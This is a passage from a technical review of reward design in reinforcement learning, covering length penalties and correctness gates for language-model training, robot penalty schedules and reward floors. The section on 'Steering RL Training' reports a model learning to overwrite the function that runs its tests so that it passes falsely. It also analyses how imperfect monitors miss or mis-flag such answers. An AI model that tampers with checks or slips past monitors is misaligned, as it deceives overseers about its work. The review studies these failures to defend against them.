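Dai and colleagues found that gating each answer separately did not prevent collapse. When they trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with Arora and Zanette's reward and α set to 0.2, accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps. Their method, GRPO-λ, ranks the prompts in each batch by the share of correct answers. It applies the gated length penalty only to the top 20% and rewards correctness alone on the rest. The table gives averages over five tests in mathematics and science, along with accuracy on AIME 2024.

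| Training | Average accuracy | Tokens, relative to the original | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 100% | 74.1% |
| Correctness only | 82.3% | 98% | 72.7% |
| Gated penalty, before collapse | 81.9% | 55% | 71.9% |
| Gated penalty, as many steps as GRPO-λ | 68.5% | 10% | 32.1% |
| GRPO-λ | 83.4% | 53% | 74.4% |

This agrees with the collapse of the correct-only run in Lee and colleagues' experiments. All-correct groups can't have contributed much at the start of Dai and colleagues' training, though they are an obvious possible cause because length alone determines their update. Dai and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had initially solved in 2 to 6 of 8 attempts. Even at a 75% success rate, only 1% of groups of 16 would be entirely correct, although such groups would become more common as the model improved.

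GRPO-λ's improvement could come from penalising the easiest prompts or simply from penalising a fifth as many prompts. A run that penalised a random fifth would have distinguished the two explanations. The comparison also covers only about 100 steps, which may be too few for a collapse to appear, since some of Lee and colleagues' runs took several hundred.

Other methods tie the penalty to accuracy in different ways. In *When to Continue Thinking* (2025), the penalty stays off until the group's accuracy reaches a threshold, and then grows with accuracy. *AALC* (2025) smoothly phases in the length term as validation accuracy approaches a target. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) increases the length term for correct answers when more of the group is correct, without using a threshold.

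In *Shorten After You're Right* (2025), Yuan, Xie and colleagues wanted to shorten answers during training, because generating answers takes up much of the computing time. Their method, earlier called Short-RL, penalises length only in correct answers and turns the penalty off if the batch's accuracy drops, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Lee and colleagues credit it with showing that penalising only correct answers can improve stability, but they consider the reason an open question.

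A penalty switch based on average accuracy doesn't by itself protect the hardest prompts. A model can be 80% accurate overall and still fail 99% of the time on some problems, and without a correctness gate, the penalty would apply to those failures too. The designer has to either apply the switch to each prompt separately or exempt wrong answers from the penalty.

GRPO gives a model little reason to keep the penalty switched off by failing often, because it compares answers only within a group. The same rule applies to every answer in the group, so a wrong answer still scores less than a correct one.

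### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

The same idea applies to bonuses. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, write it as a general rule in which an easy reward r₁ counts only if a harder reward r₂ reaches a threshold t:

r₁ counts in full if r₂ ≥ t, and as 0 otherwise

A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model trained on competition mathematics received 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. In the gated version, the second point required a correct answer. Without the gate, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. With the gate, the 7-billion-parameter model's correctness fell only slightly at first, then recovered.

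They also compared GRPO with their own algorithm, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then normalises across the batch. The averages in the last column cover five mathematics tests.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over 4,000 tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
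| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

Under GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME but lowered it by about a point on three of the other tests, so the average didn't change. Under GDPO, the average rose by 1.4 points. A difference of 3 percentage points on AIME is only about one problem. The gated models exceeded the length limit far more often, and some of their extra accuracy may come from longer answers. A fair test of the gate would compare models that use the same number of tokens.

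Reducing the weight of the length reward was a poor substitute for gating it. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, which clearly increased only at 0.25. This is partly because, under GRPO, the weight cancels in groups where every answer fails. After Liu and colleagues added the gate, the share rose steadily as they reduced the weight from 1 to 0.25.

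They also tested the simpler remedy of dropping the division by the standard deviation when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools. The reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for correct formatting was 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, ordinary GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time, GDPO 81% and GRPO without the division 0%. The division can inflate a small penalty, but in this task it also seems to have been necessary for learning from a small reward.

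### Agents and fast code

Designers often reward software agents for intermediate steps, such as opening the right file, but an agent can collect these rewards without fixing the bug. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) counts intermediate rewards only when the agent achieves the long-term objective, defined as an outcome score above a threshold. It reports that agents completed more tasks and modified the code more often.

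Gating a bonus stops the agent from exploiting intermediate rewards, but before the first success it also removes a signal the agent could have learned from, leaving the reward as sparse as if the bonus didn't exist. Gating a penalty doesn't have this drawback, because the signal it removes before the first success is harmful. *Tev* instead lets failed attempts keep their credit for progress.

A gate is easier to justify when the reward is for speed, because a program that does nothing runs very fast. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write programs for graphics processors, and rewarded speed only if the program gave correct results. The share of correct programs rose from 56% to 82%, and average speed rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of PyTorch, the standard library they used as a baseline. The model can therefore learn correctness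 and speed together under a gate, but these results don't show how much the gate contributed.

### When every answer fails

A fully gated reward teaches the model nothing when every answer in a group fails. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often this happens. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model earned no reward on 45.6% of the prompts in MATH and 82.9% in the harder DAPO-MATH. After one pass of GRPO through the data, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model did little better.

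When every advantage in a group is zero, the update may still be nonzero because, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out, GRPO usually includes a KL penalty. Agrawal and colleagues warn that this penalty could cause the model to unlearn what it had gained on hard prompts.

Their method, VeriGate, adds a second gate that opens only when all the answers fail. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses ordinary GRPO. If all are wrong, a process reward model scores each reasoning step, and each step receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps:

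cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_last

The algorithm subtracts the group average from each of these sums and divides the result by the sums' standard deviation. Every token in a step gets the resulting advantage.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the gate by removing it, so that the process reward model's scores replaced the correctness reward on every prompt. They also tried a simpler method that combines the step scores into one score per answer. The results are averages over six mathematics tests for the smaller model.

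| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| One score per answer, no gate | 10.0% |
| One score per answer, with gate | 26.7% |
| Step scores, no gate | 21.7% |
| Step scores, with gate (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Both methods did worse than GRPO without the gate and better with it, so the gate clearly matters. The value of the process reward model is less certain. Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement of about 20% over GRPO, but that is an average of relative gains. The absolute difference is 3 percentage points, and more than two-thirds of it comes from a single test, AMC. Dr. GRPO, which uses no process reward model, is only 1.2 points behind VeriGate. On a selected set of hard prompts, where the second gate should help most, correctness stayed close to zero with every method tested.

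Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if all of a prompt's sums shift by the same amount or grow by the same factor, and they present this as protection against reward hacking. But this property could also cause trouble, because it lets a tiny length penalty determine an update. Similarly, if the process reward model barely distinguishes the wrong answers, its slight preferences still produce full-sized advantages.

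Second, the sums favour answers with more steps. Suppose one wrong answer has two steps, another has four, and every step scores 0.5. Summing from each step to the end gives 1 and 0.5 for the short answer, and 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 for the long one, with an average of about 1.08. The first step of the long answer is well above average and the first step of the short one is slightly below, although both steps scored 0.5. This is a milder form of the incentive that led Gao and colleagues' model to pad its solutions. The gate limits the incentive to all-fail groups, but on hard data most groups are all-fail.

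### When training pushes down a correct answer

A gate ensures that a correct answer scores more than a wrong one, but GRPO compares each score with the group's average. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct, three score 1.0, and a longer one scores 0.8. The average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so the long answer gets an advantage of −1.73. That is the largest negative advantage possible in a group of four, and the long answer would get the same advantage if it scored 0.999.

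In *DRPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider this the main reason length penalties reduce accuracy. In their example, a group contains three correct answers of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens and three wrong ones. Arora and Zanette's formula gives the correct answers rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The penalty lowers the longest correct answer's advantage from +1 to −0.17.

Those scores assume α = 1, which is outside the range Arora and Zanette allow. At α = 0.2, the longest answer would score 0.84 and get an advantage of +0.86. No correct answer can fall below the group average if α is at most the share of wrong answers in the group. At α = 0.2, the problem can arise only when more than 80% of the answers are correct, so it mostly affects easy prompts.

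A negative advantage on a long answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The baseline doesn't change the expected update, and making long answers less frequent means lowering their probability. The harm probably comes from the effect on reasoning steps that a long solution shares with other solutions, since the model may need those steps on harder problems.

Li and colleagues' method, Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization (DRPO), compares the lengths of correct answers only with one another. Each correct answer gets the weight

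w = exp(b/λ) / average of exp(b/λ) over the correct answers, where b = 1 − ℓ/C

Here C is the maximum length, and a smaller λ favours short answers more strongly. With C = 8,000, the three correct answers in the example get weights of 1.21, 1.06 and 0.73 at λ = 0.5, and 1.86, 0.99 and 0.15 at λ = 0.1. Training raises the likelihood of correct answers in proportion to these weights and lowers the likelihood of wrong answers regardless of length. A long correct answer can have a small weight but never a negative one. The answer can still lose probability to shorter correct answers, because the probabilities have to sum to 1.

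The DRPO experiments used three DeepSeek-R1 models trained for 1,000 steps. On the 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO reduced the average answer from 3,053 tokens to 1,502 and performance by 2.6%, compared with the same algorithm without a length reward. Arora and Zanette's method reduced the average answer from 2,975 tokens to 1,841 and performance by 7.1%. On grade-school problems, DRPO reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer from 1,563 tokens to 356 and its performance by 1.1%.

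Part of DRPO's lead comes from its underlying training algorithm, which differs from that of the competing methods. With the 8-billion-parameter model, DRPO reached 69.0% accuracy, against 61.9% for Arora and Zanette's method. But the two were close, at 0.297 and 0.251, on a combined accuracy and length score that compares each method with its own version without a length reward. The gap on that score was much wider for the smaller models. Li and colleagues also tested each model every 200 steps and reported the most accurate checkpoint, so a later collapse would not appear in these results.

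### When the checker is wrong

A correctness gate makes all the reward a model can earn depend on the program that checks correctness. If the checker accepts a bad answer, the model also receives any gated reward. A fake solution can be very short, so a gated length penalty may score it above a long, genuine one. If a group of 16 contains one false pass and no real success, the false pass gets the highest possible advantage.

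*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, shows how quickly a model can learn to pass tests falsely. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. A flaw in the set-up let a program replace the function that ran its tests. Before training, 0.09% of the model's answers were false passes or attempts at them. In every run, the model discovered the flaw within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its answers on the evaluation problems were false passes, and another 14% were correct but also tampered with the tests. Correct answers became rarer towards the end of some runs. The reward had no length term, so the failure can affect any reward that relies on a checker.

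### Penalising flagged answers or discarding them

One defence is a monitor, a second program that flags suspicious answers. The designer can then subtract points from a flagged answer or leave it out of the update. *Steering RL Training* compared these two options with several monitors, using three runs for each combination and a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution.

A short calculation shows why the choice matters. If the monitor catches a share d of false passes and the penalty is P, a false pass earns 1 − dP on average. If it also flags a share f of honest attempts, and these succeed with probability q, an honest attempt earns q − fP. Honest work scores better only when

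q > 1 − (d − f)P

At P = 1, the honest success rate must exceed 20% if the monitor is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer, and 60% if it is right 70% of the time. Doubling the penalty would remove the requirement for the 90% monitor. If the designer discards flagged answers instead, fewer false passes enter the update, but those the monitor misses still earn a full point, so discarding never discourages false passes.

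The results mostly fit. With a perfect monitor, both methods worked, and the false-pass rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with discarding. Both also produced models that programmed better than those trained without the flaw, which the researchers could not fully explain. With imperfect monitors, the penalty prevented false passes more reliably. Over the whole benchmark, false passes exceeded 20% of answers in four of the discarding runs and one of the penalty runs.

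The penalty damaged programming ability more than discarding flagged answers did, because it also lowers the probability of honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with discarding did 2.3% better on problems without the flaw.

Overall accuracy poorly predicted how well a monitor prevented false passes. A monitor that read the model's internal activations was right about 80% of the time during training, and with a penalty it kept false passes at 0%. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate and made random errors, one of three penalty runs failed, and false passes averaged 15%. A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of false passes. Penalizing the answers it flagged still protected against false passes, whereas two of the three runs that discarded those answers learned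 to pass falsely, and programming ability suffered with both methods.

Discarding flagged answers can also fail when the monitor flags too many. In one run, it eventually flagged more than half of the answers, which left a much smaller batch. Honest solutions were rare, so the few false passes the monitor missed had a large effect on each update and soon became dominant.

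## Base rewards, reward floors and delayed penalties

An agent gives up on a task when attempts score less than doing nothing. Adding points can fix this only if attempts gain more than doing nothing does. If all episodes last T steps and each step earns an extra b points, every return rises by bT. The baseline rises by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. Adding 10 points to every answer in a GRPO group has no effect for the same reason.

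A constant added to each step's reward can still affect algorithms that compare returns with fixed starting estimates. Matignon and colleagues identified a threshold for these estimates in Q-learning, below which an agent repeats familiar actions and explores less. A bonus of 0.1 per step at γ = 0.99 raises that threshold from 0 to 10, so an agent whose estimates start at 0 will explore less.

A base reward affects training only if some behaviour forfeits it. Suppose a language model earns a bonus for putting its answer in a valid format, and only one of four wrong answers qualifies. After rewards are normalized within the group, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73, however small the bonus. Once every answer is valid, the bonus cancels, so it can't stop a length penalty from determining the update when all the answers are wrong.

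Raising the reward for a correct answer has the same effect in the attempt model as reducing the penalty. With a penalty of 0.05 points per attempt and a success rate of 1%, the reward must exceed 5 points for attempts to gain points on average. A larger reward has no effect in an all-fail group, because no answer receives it.

### Paying an agent to stay

A survival bonus is a reward the agent receives for each step it stays in the episode. In the earlier example of searching a website, the agent loses 0.01 points per click, can click at most 50 times, and earns 1 point for finding the page. The table shows how a bonus per click changes the scores if quitting carries no penalty.

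| Bonus per click | Quit at once | Search 50 clicks and fail | Find page at click 20 | Find page at click 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.012 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.04 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.01, plus the same for each click left over after success | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

A per-click bonus equal to the click penalty removes the agent's incentive to quit early, but also its incentive to finish quickly. With any larger bonus, delay increases the total reward. With a bonus of 0.05, the best policy is to find the page on the last click, and an agent that clicks aimlessly for the whole episode outscores one that finds the page promptly.

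The reward in the last row avoids both problems by also giving a successful agent points for the clicks it didn't need. An agent loses the bonus only if it quits, and it still scores higher if it finds the page sooner. This reward is the same as deducting points for the remaining clicks when an agent quits, with 0.5 points added to every episode.

A walking robot's episode usually ends when it falls. A survival bonus rewards it for staying upright, but it can earn the same bonus more safely by standing still. If the bonus is 1 point per step and an attempt to walk has a 50% chance of ending the episode 250 steps early, the attempt loses 125 points on average. An untrained policy therefore scores higher by trying to walk only if walking earns it more than 125 points on average from other rewards.

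One way to limit this is to end the episode when the robot stops making progress. *GeCCo* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-legged robot to place its feet on a sequence of targets. The robot earned a survival bonus with a weight of 10, twice that of the task reward, plus up to 10 more for keeping its body at the right height. But the episode also ended if the robot went eight seconds without completing the current set of targets, so it could not stand still and collect the bonus for long. The paper did not test the bonus separately.

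*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* penalised falls instead of adding a bonus. Its reward consisted of penalties, which a robot could have stopped by falling over, so a fall incurred a penalty of 1. The researchers did not tune this value but set the other penalties relative to it, since only the ratios affect the final behaviour.

### Reward floors

A reward floor limits how much a penalty can take away. The reward in Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, has a floor at zero. Their robots follow commands for speed and turning, and each step earns

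r = max(task + k(0.05 − penalties), 0) + 0.05k

The factor k rises from 0 to 1 as training progresses. The task reward is at most 3 points, including up to 2 for matching the commanded velocity. The penalties cover torque, jerky motion, collisions and more than a dozen other things. The software multiplies all of these by the length of a time step. A robot that stays up always earns at least 0.05k per step, so it has no negative score to escape by falling.

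A smoother alternative multiplies the task reward by exp(−penalties). The table compares the two with plain subtraction for a command to walk forward at 1 metre per second. The task reward uses Bohlinger and Peters' formula for velocity, without the terms for turning and survival, and the penalties are invented.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Penalties | Subtraction | Floor at zero | Multiplication |
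|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Stagger at half speed | 0.74 | 2 | −1.26 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Stagger more smoothly | 0.74 | 1.5 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Flail at half speed | 0.74 | 10 | −9.26 | 0 | 0.00003 |
| Walk well | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.21 |

When penalties are subtracted from the task reward without a floor, standing still scores 1.3 points more than staggering. The floor reduces that lead to 0.04, which remains because a robot that stands still earns a little task reward and incurs no penalty. With the floor, staggering more smoothly still scores 0 until the robot's penalties fall below its task reward, so the robot learns nothing from the improvement before then.

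Multiplication keeps the ranking between the two ways of staggering and puts both above standing still. But when penalties are large, a flailing robot scores almost nothing, and flailing faster or more smoothly would barely change its score. The penalty weight still needs careful tuning, because it determines whether a robot's reward early in training is small or practically zero.

Both forms can also change which policy is best, because they limit how much reward a penalty can remove on any one step. Suppose a robot earns 2 points of task reward per step for ten steps and incurs 10 points of penalties. With a floor, it scores 10 points if the penalties are spread evenly, but 18 if they all fall on one step, because it loses only that step's 2 points. With multiplication, it scores about 7 points in the first case and 18 in the second. A designer who worries about rare, damaging jolts would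 want the evenly spread penalties to score higher.

With a sparse reward, it matters whether the floor applies to each step or to the whole episode. In Continuous Mountain Car, only the step that reaches the flag has a positive reward. A floor on every step would cancel all the energy penalties before that one, leaving no incentive to save energy. A floor on the episode's total would act as a correctness gate, because failures would score 0 and successes would score 100 minus an energy penalty of at most 99.9. A floor on the total would also act as a correctness gate for a language model that earns 1 point for a correct answer, as long as the penalty on a correct answer stays below 1.

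With either form, the designer still has to choose weights. *Walk These Ways* (2022) gives examples of legged robots for which a fixed set of auxiliary rewards works well on one task and causes failure on another. Tuning these rewards by hand is slow because each adjustment requires another round of training and deployment.

### Introducing penalties late

If penalties discourage attempts while success is rare, a designer can delay them until success is more common. In the attempt model, a policy that starts with a 1% success rate and no penalty reaches the break-even rate of 5% after about 150 updates. By then its attempt rate has risen from 50% to 67%. If the penalty begins at that point, attempts don't lose points on average, so training never pushes the policy away from them. With the full penalty from the start, the attempt rate would have fallen to 16%.

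The difference is larger if the starting success rate is 0.1%. Without a penalty, the policy takes about 1,700 updates to break even and by then attempts the task 79% of the time. With the penalty, it would almost never attempt the task by that point.

*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* introduced such a schedule for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a dog, which stood still under high penalties and moved unnaturally under low ones. The researchers multiplied every cost by a factor k, except the costs that defined the task, such as the error in the robot's velocity. After each training iteration, they updated k by the rule

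k ← k^0.997

starting from k = 0.3. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power slightly below 1 brings it slightly closer to 1. The factor reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. It can't start at 0, because 0 to any positive power is still 0.

They recommend choosing k's starting value by watching whether the robot stands still during the first hundred or so iterations, and setting the exponent so that k gets close to 1 by the end of training. They suspect many other rising schedules would work as well. The penalties still affected the trained robot's behaviour despite the delay. Given the same commands, it used an average torque of 8.2 newton-metres, compared with 11.7 for the best existing controller, and followed the commands more accurately.

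Aractingi and colleagues had the same problem with Solo12, a smaller robot, and used a factor that rose linearly from 0 to 1. Their reward was dense but gave the robot little reason to move when commanded to move slowly. The reward for following a command is 6 × exp(−error²), so a robot told to walk at 0.3 metres per second earns 5.5 of the 6 points by standing still. Walking perfectly adds only half a point, and the penalties for clumsy movement can easily exceed that. Training also began with the slowest commands.

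The experiment compared several training schemes, with three runs each. Robots trained without the penalty schedule kept their penalties low but followed commands poorly, and they ended with a lower total reward than robots trained with it. Both groups faced the full penalties by the end, so the robots trained without the schedule had fallen into a learning trap, in which a higher-scoring policy exists but training fails to find it.

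However, robots that had the penalty schedule but trained on rough ground from the beginning also followed commands poorly. Delaying the penalties was therefore not enough by itself, and part of the improvement may have come from starting on flat ground. Robots trained only to follow commands, and never penalized during training, followed them very well but scored far worse on the full reward because they incurred such large penalties.

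Delaying a penalty doesn't change the final trade-off, which depends on the final weights. When Aractingi and colleagues raised the weight on power loss from 0 to 10, average power at top speed fell from 17.7 to 7.7 watts, while velocity error grew from 0.08 to 0.20 metres per second. Above 10, training stopped producing good policies. If a penalty is so heavy that the best policy is to stand still, introducing it slowly delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

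A penalty that follows a fixed schedule can also grow faster than the agent improves. At a 1% success rate in the attempt model, starting the penalty at 30% of its full size reduces the gradient against attempting to an eighth, but the gradient still discourages attempts. The penalty is harmless only while it stays below the average reward from an attempt, so it is safer to raise it as performance improves.

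Atanassov and colleagues started the penalties on misplaced feet at 0 and increased them with a difficulty level. The level went up when the robot completed at least 10 sets of targets in an episode and down when it completed fewer than 5. If the penalties had discouraged the robot from stepping, its level would have dropped and the penalties would have shrunk. However, the penalties on energy use and jerky motion had fixed weights, and the researchers did not compare the changing foot penalties with constant ones.

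Rudin and colleagues relied on their temporary bonus for moving towards the target and did not delay the penalties. They argue that their penalties don't conflict with the task, because the robot is rewarded for where it ends up and not for its speed. That argument applies to the finished policy, but an untrained robot that never gets near the target still does best by keeping its penalties low, which is why it needed the bonus at first.

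### Weights that adjust during training

The Lagrangian method replaces a fixed penalty with a limit. The designer specifies how much cost C an episode may incur on average, say d, and the agent maximises

task reward − λ(C − d)

After each update, the algorithm also adjusts the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here η is a small step size. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls towards zero while it stays below.

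In Continuous Mountain Car, a car that applies random forces uses about 33 points of energy per episode. A fixed penalty encourages it to reduce that to zero. If the penalty instead enforces a limit of 20 points per episode, the penalty weight λ rises at first but stops growing once the car has weakened its forces by about 22%, which is enough to meet the limit. When λ reaches zero, saving more energy no longer raises the score.

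That removes the incentive to idle but doesn't help the car find the flag. The weight also reacts late. An untrained agent may exceed the limit for a long time, and λ may grow so large that energy use falls well below the limit before λ comes down again. The limit must also be achievable. A good climb uses less than 10 points of energy, so a limit of 20 leaves plenty of room. If no successful policy could meet the limit, λ would keep rising until idling scored best.

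*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) tested a different way of adapting the weights, called ROGER, on a simulated four-legged robot. Training on forward speed alone made the robot tilt by more than 30 degrees. With ROGER, the robot almost never violated its limits, and its final speed was not significantly different from the speed it reached when trained on speed alone (p = 0.54), though this does not rule out a loss of speed.

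The term "Lagrangian penalty" sometimes refers to a penalty whose weight never changes, as it does in *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* by Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025). They trained three simulated aircraft to collect data from four sensors on the ground and then fly to a destination. The penalty was 1 point per step. At the end of an episode, the aircraft also lost points in proportion to the data they had left behind and their distance from the destination. The table compares this graded penalty with two alternatives over 30 trials each.

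| Penalty for an unfinished task | Steps needed after training |
|---|---|
| Graded by how much remained | 18.1 |
| Large and fixed | 105.8 |
| None | 27.8 |

Training without a final penalty converged fastest but found a slower route. The large fixed penalty did worst, even though it ranks every success above every failure. A lack of successes probably isn't the only cause, because the aircraft trained without a final penalty learned to finish. The size of the penalty may be the cause, since each switch between success and failure then changes the return greatly and makes the updates noisy. Patel and colleagues found a similar effect in their perceptron model, where the noise grew with the square of the penalty. With the graded penalty, the return also reflects how close each failure came to success.

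### Skipping batches without a reward

An algorithm can also ignore penalties in any batch of episodes that contains no task reward. In the attempt model, 73% of batches of 64 episodes contain no success, so skipping those batches would discard most of the updates that favour idling. This wouldn't be enough, because the remaining batches average 1.17 successes among about 32 attempts, so each attempt still scores about −0.014 on average, compared with 0 for idling. With batches of 16, each attempt in the remaining batches averages about +0.07, because one success outweighs the penalties on roughly eight attempts.

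Skipping can therefore reverse the incentive, but only because it discards evidence of failure. A policy trained this way would act as if success were more likely than it is, and might keep trying a task that was never worth attempting.

*Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) tested the rule as an optional addition to a method that trains two agents together in a simplified strategy game. The auxiliary agent learns from a shaped reward, and the main agent only from the sparse one. At first, the auxiliary agent chooses 95% of the actions, which exposes the main agent to successes it would rarely achieve by itself. The auxiliary agent's share then falls to zero.

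The researchers added the skipping rule because the main agent sometimes settled early on a useless policy, which they blamed on too many updates from unrewarded play. The table gives the average sparse reward over ten runs. In the first task, the agent earns a point for each combat unit, and in the second, it earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

| Training | Build combat units | Defeat a random opponent |
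|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Sparse reward, with skipping | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Shaped reward | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Guidance, slow handover | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Guidance, slow handover, with skipping | 6.96 | 0.52 |
| Guidance, quick handover | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Guidance, quick handover, with skipping | 9.48 | −0.05 |

In the first task, skipping rescued the quick handover but lowered the slow handover's score. In the second, it helped the slow handover. It never helped the agent that learned from the sparse reward alone, whose score on an easier task fell from 3.30 to 0. Huang and Ontañón call the results inconclusive. Their rewards didn't include a penalty for effort, so the experiment doesn't test whether skipping prevents an agent from learning to idle.

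The guidance itself had a clearer benefit. Agents trained on the shaped reward gathered every available resource before building any combat units, because gathering also earned points. With a quick handover and skipping, the main agent learned to gather resources and build combat units at the same time. In one recorded match against the random opponent, an agent trained on the shaped reward still had not won after 6,000 time steps, while a guided agent was about to win after 440.

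### When bonuses flood the reward

When the extra terms add up to too much, an agent may gather resources instead of winning. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) call the extreme case reward flooding in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They asked language models to write reward functions for MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, and trained agents on them with PPO. In one task, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave the agent 0.02 points for every forward move. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time.

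Under this reward, circling earned more than reaching the goal, so more training would only have made the agent better at circling. Reaching the goal earns at most 1 point in MiniGrid. At the discount factor used in training, 0.99, an agent that circles and spends three of every four steps moving forward collects about 1.5 points. An agent that reaches the goal in 30 steps collects less than 1.3, even if every step earns the bonus.

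Another generated function gave 0.2 points for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. Holding the key for 25 steps therefore gave as much reward as opening the door. In a short trial, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. Using these results, the language model removed the reward for holding the key and added one for progress across the grid, which raised success to 67%. After two more revisions and full training, success reached 99%. The final version rewarded only one-time milestones and penalised the agent after 60 steps of stagnation, so the agent could not avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

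The revisions helped on average across ten runs, but the table shows that the results depended on the kind of feedback. KeyCorridor is a harder task that also involves finding a key.

| Reward function | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| First attempt by the language model | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised using success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using the same figures and a list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
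| Revised using the figures, the list and an automatic diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by a person | 100.0% | 29.2% |

The list of common mistakes, which included a warning against bonuses for every step, accounts for much of the improvement. The automatic diagnosis may have added more, but its advantage over the list alone could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues included such warnings and a full description of the software in the first request, later revisions helped much less consistently. Across three language models and two tasks, average success rose in five of the six cases and fell in the other, but no difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

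Their diagnosis flags a reward function when the average reward exceeds 0.5 but fewer than 20% of episodes succeed. This catches flooding, but it can also flag a reward function that is producing slow progress. In a small test with three runs per version, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% after the researchers removed this check. In simulated running tasks, which have no definition of success, the check raised a false alarm every time, and the language model then deleted useful parts of the reward.

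Some tasks needed no extra reward. In LavaGap, where the agent has to cross a room without touching lava, the sparse reward alone led to 64% success, compared with 54% for the revised reward functions and 38% for the first versions.

A small bonus can also ruin training. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) added a dense reward for predictions when training a language-model agent in WebShop, a simulated online store. With GRPO, the agent's score fell from 60.4% to 1.0%. When the researchers kept the bonus and subtracted the group's mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation, the score was 59.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the recovery suggests that the division had enlarged the bonus, as it enlarges small penalties in an all-fail group.
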